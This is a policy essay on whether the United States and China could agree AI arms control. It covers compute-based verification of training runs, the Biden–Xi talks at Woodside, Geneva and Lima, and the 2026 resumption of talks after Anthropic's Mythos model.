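Kissinger and Allison proposed talks without naming anything for the two governments to limit. Drafters of an agreement would have to decide how much of nuclear arms control to copy, and by 2026 specialists gave opposite answers. In June, Ferguson called for a détente between Washington and Beijing built on AI arms control, as Kissinger had recommended in the last year of his life. In July, Dodge and Hochberg replied to such ideas in a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can limit.

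### Counting chips instead of missiles

An AI model is a computer file, which makes it harder to inspect than a missile silo, which is large, fixed and visible from orbit. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Kissinger and Allison had conceded much of this when they called AI conceptual and hard to observe.

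Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Most proposals for verification therefore start from a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run needs permission or is forbidden. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, admit that this is a substitute. Ideally governments would ban dangerous AI itself, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule.

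The inspectors would have to follow new chips from the factory, find the chips already in use, and check what the owners of known chips do with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking new chips is manageable because few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms, two of them South Korean, make the special memory that AI chips need. An agreement could require these companies to register every chip and report where it goes.

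*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check a known data centre without exposing its owner's secrets. The operator declares what the chips have been doing and saves records during the training run. Inspectors choose a stretch of the run and repeat it on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration for that stretch is probably true. Power meters then show whether the chips did undeclared work, since a secret run would use extra electricity. Devices on the network cables, security features inside the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services would provide further checks.

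Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress, though whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Harack and colleagues thought, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), that verification in data centres was possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm was building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips in the summer of 2026. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, but both governments would have to let them in.

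### One training run in numbers

Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, gives an idea of what inspectors could look for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of computing, estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 for other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by three-quarters because chips seldom run at full power. The result is about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run. The estimated total cost was about $490 million. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on vague public statements by xAI.

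If the Grok 4 training run had lasted 100 days, it would have used about 102,500 chips around the clock and drawn some 131 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the buildings. Someone who stayed at that threshold to avoid detection would need almost three years to repeat the run. By then the model would be far out of date, because the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

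Outsiders can already do some of this counting in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) draws on satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The United States checked Soviet compliance with the 1972 limits on missile launchers in much the same way, without sending inspectors to the Soviet Union.

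Smaller training runs are much harder to find. Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so each H100 performed roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, runs of different sizes would take:

| Operations in the run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 103 days | 2.8 years | 28 years | 281 years |
| 10²⁶ | 21 days | 205 days | 5.6 years | 56 years |
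| 10²⁵ | 2 days | 21 days | 205 days | 5.6 years |
| 10²⁴ | 5 hours | 2 days | 21 days | 205 days |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Four of the draft agreements they compare would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The chips in a single container could exceed the strictest limit in about seven months. The agreement with that limit would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which inspectors would first have to find.

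A government that tried to hide its chips could conceal more. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's count to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

### Cheaper training and open models

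Monitoring compute can verify an agreement only as long as dangerous abilities require very large training runs. The largest runs are still growing. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the total for Grok 4. But late in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the company's strongest models may well have used more. Even so, a site with 10,000 chips, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months.

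Better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If language models followed the same trend, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years. Governments could hardly stop the research behind such savings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so advancing the frontier still takes more chips than that.

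Dodge and Hochberg cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. At the roughly $2 per chip-hour that Epoch assumed for Grok 4, $6 million buys three million chip-hours, which 1,000 chips can supply in about four months. Dodge and Hochberg also think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. If so, the savings depended partly on other companies' expensive training runs, and limiting those runs would slow imitators too.

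R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning its developer published the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify it. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, as Lamberth and Scharre stress, so chip inspectors can do little once the model is public. An agreement would also have to cover the release of models and their protection against theft, because a trained model, unlike a finished warhead, can be copied.

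Verification is therefore more feasible than Kissinger and Allison assumed, but that may not last. Within a few years, governments could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, but stopping everyone else from reproducing the previous year's advances would be much harder. A limit on MIRVs was likewise easiest to check before the technology was fully developed.

### Would China agree to limits while it is behind?

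The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles only once it had roughly caught up with the United States and neither side could hope to win a nuclear war. Leaders in the AI race may still hope to win. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump on the race in July 2026: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President J.D. Vance on the idea of an American pause: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

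China is much further behind in chips than in models. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chan told a congressional committee in April that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. Beijing could therefore refuse limits on AI until it catches up, as it has refused limits on nuclear weapons.

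Ferguson draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that Moscow waited until it had caught up, but thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind and so exposed to an American attack. His main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 and offered to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. Ferguson compares that period to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

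Ferguson fears that Xi will act before the United States can use its advantage. China could, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and so gain control of TSMC without an invasion. To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, through an arrangement like the nuclear nonproliferation regime.

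The history Ferguson cites does not support his view of China's likely response. When only the United States had the bomb, Stalin refused international control and hurried to build his own. Ferguson answers that Truman was restrained and that Beijing cannot expect the same restraint from the present administration. But a government that fears attack may want the weapon it lacks more than an agreement, as Stalin did.

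Dodge and Hochberg agree with Ferguson that China has reason to want AI arms control while it is behind, and they see this as a reason for the United States to refuse. They think a treaty would slow the United States, where courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese laboratories ignored it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record of cheating. The danger is real, but a treaty can survive some cheating if the other side discovers it before it matters. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

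Rivals have also agreed on limits before they were equal. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles when it accepted the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. The ban protected both populations from fallout and let both countries keep building weapons. China's weaker position is therefore a greater obstacle to a cap on the power of AI models than to an agreement on terrorism, accidents or loss of control, which would not require China to accept second place.

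### Asking for help while withholding chips

In November 2023 The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described a conflict between two kinds of containment. The American chip controls of October 2022 were containment in the Cold War sense, since they kept an important technology from a rival. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the word to mean keeping AI itself from doing harm, which requires China's help. The Strategist doubted that Washington could achieve both.

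The conflict was no closer to a solution in 2026. Fudan University noted that, around the time of the Trump–Xi summit in May, a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment and further restrict China's access. The same month, Anthropic argued for tighter controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc while they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT. Those restrictions did not decide the nuclear balance, because by 1968 the Soviet Union could build all the warheads it wanted without Western help. American chips, however, could still change the balance in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than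 it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

China's need for chips could also help the United States reach an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, Washington might replace some sweeping bans with narrower ones. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn how China uses it. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the United States often cannot tell today. But China might later expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

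Dodge and Hochberg prefer to deny China as much computing power as possible. They admit that the present export controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take this as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but it is just as much a problem for their own policy, which depends on tracking the same chips. They also write that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet strict export controls would amount to a ceiling on China's supply.

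Denial also gives China a reason to build a supply chain that the United States cannot monitor. The Horinger data centre runs on Huawei chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the United States and its allies will keep their hold on key technologies for five to ten years. A system that tracks chips from TSMC's factories cannot track Chinese chips unless Beijing admits inspectors to its plants.

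### Two superpowers, several companies

Kissinger and Allison's claim that only the United States and China could train the most advanced models still held in late 2026. Ferguson observed that the most advanced model from Mistral, the leading European company, ranked 114th on one list. Chan reported that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years.

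A US-Chinese agreement that relied on counting chips would also need the cooperation of TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers, and of the authorities in Taipei, The Hague and Seoul. Taiwan's participation would be especially awkward because Beijing does not recognise its government. The 1972 limits on missile launchers depended less on third countries, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each count the other's launchers with its own satellites.

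Private companies make most of the decisions that an agreement would have to govern. Ferguson estimates that there are about five serious competitors, though there may be as few as two or as many as a dozen. Washington and Beijing could regulate them, but neither is organised to do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no institution on either side is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models. Both governments might therefore lack anyone with the authority to discuss a technical limit.

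The claim about two powers is weakest when it comes to who can use a dangerous model. Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after Hiroshima, and France fifteen. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of the text model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. If Anthropic was right about how soon others would match Mythos, a pact between two governments would delay the spread of such models by only months unless both stopped their companies from publishing them. Such a ban would require Chinese companies to give up a successful way of winning users abroad.

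### An industry as well as a weapon

Armies, hospitals, banks and schools all use AI. In a May 2023 article, Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments agreeing on "No industrialization". They look instead for particular uses that governments could restrict, and they derive the conditions for success from earlier attempts at arms control.

Governments give up a weapon more readily if it has little military value and people find it horrible or destabilising. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments have come much closer to abolishing chemical weapons than nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because chemical weapons are less useful. A limit is also more likely to last if it is clear, armed forces are unlikely to break it by accident, the parties can verify it and few countries have to agree.

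It is especially hard to write a clear ban on a new technology. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany then released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers defines the weapon by its purpose rather than its technical features. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, and has held so far.

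A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches meets most of the conditions. It is clear and needs few parties, and a country with submarines at sea loses little by making it, because it can retaliate without handing the decision to a machine. But as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a rival could not observe whether the country was keeping the promise. Even if inspectors examined the software, the government could change it the day after they left. Partly for this reason, Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to face severe political difficulties.

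A numerical limit on training runs would be clear, and inspectors could look for large data centres, but it would restrict an industry in which both governments have placed great hopes. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so inspectors would spend much of their time watching ordinary business. The number of sites is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, compared with Ferguson's figure of 436 working nuclear reactors.

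Governments thus find it easiest to renounce the uses of AI that are hardest to check, and are least willing to limit training runs, which are easiest to check. This is a more serious problem for Kissinger and Allison than AI's civilian uses, because nuclear power has those too. Unverified promises can still be useful. Lamberth and Scharre give examples of restraint without a formal agreement, such as the limited deployment of anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. They conclude that governments usually keep such limits, with or without a treaty, because they fear a response in kind. A promise about nuclear launches could last on that basis, since neither country would gain much by breaking it.

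### Has a great power ever gone without?

Biological weapons are the obvious test of Kissinger and Allison's claim that no great power forgoes a technology it fears in a rival's hands. Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which secretly enlarged its own programme. The 1972 treaty banning them did not provide for inspections, and Moscow did not admit its violations until 1992. The case supports Kissinger and Allison's warning about trust more than their claim that great powers never show such restraint.

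Their rule fits Kissinger's ABM Treaty less well. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's missile defences, yet they agreed not to develop, test or deploy them at sea, in the air or in space, years before anyone had a working system of that kind. Neither had to give up the technology alone, and each could watch the other by satellite. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars by James Morrow, who found that "Unilateral restraint is rare" but that fear of reciprocal violations often led both sides to comply. This history is a stronger argument against one country pausing alone than against a pause that both countries can verify.

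In both cases, the United States had nuclear forces to protect it if the Soviet Union cheated. A government that limits AI would need similar protection. It would still have its nuclear forces if a rival secretly let software into the chain of command. Those forces would help less if the rival secretly trained a much better model and used it to overtake the country's economy or break into its computer networks.

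## November 2023–January 2025: the Biden–Xi talks on AI

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, and American officials wanted the same promise from China. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, a month after Kissinger and Allison had urged them to discuss AI at a summit. They agreed to open official talks on AI, but neither government announced anything about nuclear weapons. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. In Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

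### What Washington wanted before Woodside

The State Department first sought support from many countries at once, presenting a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 as a list of voluntary norms for governments to endorse. The text repeated the 2022 promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. By November the department had removed this passage. Bonnie Jenkins, its ambassador-at-large for arms control, said the subject needed "much more discussion" and that the passage might have kept some governments from signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*. By then, forty-five other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

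Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense that the White House also hoped to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. A later account by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, supports her. He wrote that the sentence the presidents approved in Lima took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun by the time they met at Woodside.

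*Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, reported that the two leaders would promise at Woodside not to use AI in weapons such as drones or in the control of nuclear warheads. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense doubted that any pledge would amount to a ban. Neither government had shown any sign of accepting binding limits on military AI, and a US president arguably could not make such a commitment without Congress.

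Former American officials disagree about how much Beijing wanted to talk. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Americans pushed hard to put AI on the leaders' agenda and at first got "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented the American export controls. He thought they became willing to talk when they saw that the world expected the two countries to show leadership and that they would give up little by discussing AI. McGuire, who had led US–China AI policy on the same council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government had "long sought such a dialogue".

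Both men may be right if the two governments had different talks in mind. Two days before the summit, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop predicted that Beijing would use an AI working group "to complain about tech controls" (Semafor, *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, 2023). Washington also had reason to be cautious. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Semafor that American diplomats had proposed talks on military AI before and felt that the Chinese side had not engaged seriously.

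### The Woodside summit, 15 November 2023

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI. The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". Biden told reporters afterwards that the two countries would bring their experts together to discuss risk and safety.

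The Chinese version puts more emphasis on cooperation. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the presidents had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI". The ministry listed AI beside climate change as a new field for "mutually beneficial cooperation" and reported that Biden was ready to cooperate more on both. It did not connect the AI talks with risk or safety.

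According to the ministry, Xi also complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were stifling China's technological progress, and he asked Biden to lift the sanctions. The White House reported that Biden intended to continue preventing advanced American technology from being used against the United States. So the presidents had agreed that their officials would talk about AI, but not on whether the talks would be about its dangers or China's access to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance were unclear.

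In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published on 11 May 2026, the Los Angeles Times described more ambitious American and Chinese intentions. It reported that Xi and Wang Yi had appeared convinced that Washington and Beijing needed a channel for AI emergencies, like the telephone line for nuclear crises. Neither government's readout mentions such a channel. Sullivan told the newspaper he believed the Chinese leaders were sincere "at a conceptual level" and had authorised the talks, but that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

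### The Geneva meeting, 14 May 2024

Officials took six months to arrange the first session. In the meantime the two governments worked together at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI by consensus in March. China co-sponsored that resolution, and the United States later co-sponsored a Chinese one.

American officials tried to keep expectations low. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024), one told reporters that the United States was not seeking a joint statement or technical collaboration, and that its technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The purpose was to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI. The officials declined to say whether they would propose keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head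 to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that one of them compared the meeting to Cold War talks with the Soviet Union and said the Americans would also raise the Chinese armed forces' growing use of AI.

The table combines the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs translated in *China's readout*.

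| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other participants | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce | Officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
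| View of global rules | Governments should build a consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should take the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI |

Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, so the meeting was poorly suited to a detailed discussion of military AI. The Americans brought officials from the Department of Commerce, which administers the chip controls, although the White House had ruled out negotiating over those controls.

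*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, compares the two governments' summaries of the talks. Each government published its own complaint and omitted the other's. The White House complained of China's misuse of AI but did not explain what misuse it meant. The Chinese ministry said that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI and would carry out what their presidents had agreed at Woodside, but it announced no new agreement.

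### Why the Chinese delegation dismissed loss of control

People who attended described a worse meeting than the official summaries suggest. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials treated its concern about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared dangers, while China sent diplomats to complain about chips. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) also describes a mismatch between American technical specialists and Chinese foreign policy experts.

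The Chinese list of participants only partly supports this description. It includes the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, any of which could have sent people who understood AI. They may have sent generalists, or their specialists may have let the diplomats speak. The American delegation's leaders were themselves policy officials. The former American officials' recollections are better evidence of what the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss than of how much its members knew.

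One of Sullivan's two explanations for the Chinese attitude was that officials there "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. McGuire traces this suspicion to Chinese military strategists who regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. A Chinese official who had read these strategists might well have doubted that the United States was concerned about the safety of Chinese AI while it was withholding chips from China.

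Sullivan's other explanation was that China had different plans for AI. The leading American companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, while Beijing was encouraging Chinese companies to apply AI to factories, robots and other parts of the economy. American worries about loss of control, and about misaligned systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, therefore seemed "a bit abstract" to Chinese officials. If only American companies were trying to build AGI, they could also regard loss of control as an American problem.

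Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva meeting, doubts the second explanation. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. His objection applies more to Chinese companies than to the officials in Geneva, who may have known less about frontier models than the companies' engineers.

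Sheehan's account suggests that the officials may have had no agreed position. He told ChinaTalk that the 2024 version of a Chinese government-backed framework on AI risks contained very little about loss of control or similar dangers. The 2025 version had more, but people involved in Chinese policy told him in September 2025 that the subject was on the agenda and they did not yet know what they thought of it. Officials who met a foreign delegation more than a year earlier would have had good reason to keep to export controls, on which they had clear instructions.

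All the detailed accounts of the Geneva meeting come from Americans, who gave them two years later, when Washington was debating whether to resume the talks. McGuire was also arguing for tighter export controls, and his description of the meeting supports that policy. The Chinese readout confirms the complaint about American restrictions but doesn't show whether the delegation dismissed loss of control. Sullivan's essay gives a milder account, in which he concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work.

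### Why no second round followed

Neither government announced a date for another session in its summary of the Geneva talks. Two years later, Geopolitechs noted in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the Geneva meeting was still the only official US–China dialogue on AI.

The public record contains no decision to end the talks. They most likely stopped because each government wanted to discuss the subject on which the other would not compromise. Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" exchange, which would have loosened controls on AI chips in return for Chinese commitments on safety. Without the prospect of such an exchange, China had little to gain from a second technical discussion, and the Americans did not want to hear the same complaint again.

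The US presidential election, less than six months after Geneva, may also have mattered. If the Chinese government expected the work to take years, it had little reason to hurry before it knew who would win. This is an inference from Sullivan's remark about urgency, and no Chinese official is on record giving this reason.

The two governments kept talking about AI. Gewirtz recalls that Sullivan also discussed it with Wang Yi, and officials continued to negotiate over the nuclear statement. The statement was easier to agree on than the Geneva agenda because China could accept it without adopting the American view of loss of control.

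### The Lima statement, 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

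China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the English text of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), used the same words for the nuclear sentence and nearly the same ones for military AI. The governments had evidently agreed on the wording in advance, which they had not done for the whole AI passage at Woodside. The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but both governments placed it in their passage on AI. The state news agency Xinhua made the connection explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which describes human control "instead of AI".

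China had not made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). When the Geneva talks opened, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security had called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, 2024). But agreeing to the statement with the United States was politically difficult for Beijing, because it meant openly departing from the position of Russia, China's closest major partner, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

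China had also seemed unwilling only weeks earlier. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter recalled that Beijing had refused that autumn to endorse a document from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Two possible motives, neither documented, are that Beijing preferred a sentence negotiated between equals to a text drafted by a group of countries, or that it wanted to end on good terms with Biden before dealing with Donald Trump, who had just won the election.

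Sullivan was modest about the immediate benefit. He told the reporters that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that over the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never agree on anything in either field, and he thought they had to start with a basic principle and build from there.

Sullivan also called the statement nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control. He used the first term for measures to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, and the second for limits on how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. Under Schelling and Halperin's wider definition, the statement counts as arms control. Sullivan's wording had a practical advantage, since China had long refused to negotiate over the size of its arsenal.

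### What the statement left out

The presidents did not define "human control" or "the decision". If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended an immediate counterattack, a president with ten minutes to decide could approve the recommendation without being able to check it. This would satisfy the Lima wording even if the warning was false, because a human made the decision. The American, British and French promise of 2022 went further. It covered the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, so it would at least have required people to be involved in assessing the warning.

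The Lima wording also does not specify which human must be in control, so a government could leave the decision to a president or a junior officer. It does not prevent software from choosing the targets once a person has given the order. Such details would have been hard to negotiate, partly because they involve procedures that both governments keep secret.

The statement provides no way to verify compliance. Neither government promised to show the other how its launch procedures work, exchange information about the software in them or report accidents. Sullivan acknowledges in his essay that AI is harder to verify than missiles.

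The sentence also has no legal force. The two governments published it in separate accounts of a meeting, not in a treaty, and set no penalty for violating it. A later president could abandon it without giving notice. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

McGuire thinks the statement was sensible but does not think the two countries can use it as a model. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which Washington and Beijing would willingly give up the advantages of AI, and that China would be far less likely to accept limits on developing AI itself. The negotiating record partly supports his view. More than a year of work produced one sentence about a risk that nobody considered imminent, and the talks on frontier AI produced no agreed text.

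### Sullivan's advice to the next administration

Neither government mentioned a second round of AI talks in its account of the Lima meeting. Xi again protested against American restrictions on technology at the meeting. Sullivan defended the controls on advanced chips as narrow and necessary for national security, and told reporters he would urge Trump's team to keep them. During the transition, he also told incoming officials that they "should really pick up that dialogue" on AI.

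Sullivan saw no contradiction in recommending that the United States both stay ahead of China and negotiate with it. In an interview shortly before he left office, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he argued that the government had to work with AI companies to protect America's early lead and shape the rules for the whole world. He warned that failure could put "extremely powerful and lethal weapons" into many more hands. The new officials agreed about staying ahead but, as he later told the Los Angeles Times, "didn't seem particularly interested" in the talks.

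## 2025–2026: the talks lapse and resume under Trump

The official talks on AI lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. They resumed in 2026, when a new American model raised fears that AI could break into banks and power grids. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents.

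Most of this was either dialogue, in which officials exchange views, or confidence-building. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate, see more of what the other is doing and avoid accidental escalation. Arms control in the strict sense requires both governments to accept a limit on a weapon or its use. The only result of the three summits that might qualify is an understanding on military decisions that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on television. It does not appear in China's account of the meeting.

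### Why the talks lapsed in 2025

The incoming officials had shown little interest when Jake Sullivan urged them to continue the dialogue, and a trade war soon dominated relations with China. Trump raised tariffs, and China responded with export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in Geneva in 2025, a year after the AI talks there, but they met to discuss trade.

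Trump also saw AI mainly as a race with China. Lonergan quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." This view gave him little reason to discuss restraint with Beijing. Beijing had little reason to press him, because the 2024 Geneva meeting had brought it no relief from American chip controls. These priorities are enough to explain why the talks lapsed, even without a formal decision to end them.

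### Mythos and the fear for banks and infrastructure

The new model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. An attacker who finds a flaw before the software's makers do can use it until someone notices. Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries depend on much of the same software. A successful attack on one large bank could hurt others, because a bank that can't trust its records has to stop making payments that other banks are waiting for.

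Other developers would probably match Mythos before long, so Washington had to worry about what a Chinese model or a criminal group might soon do to American companies, while Beijing had to worry about what the United States could already do to China. Having the best model could not completely protect either country, because its hospitals and power stations would still have old software.

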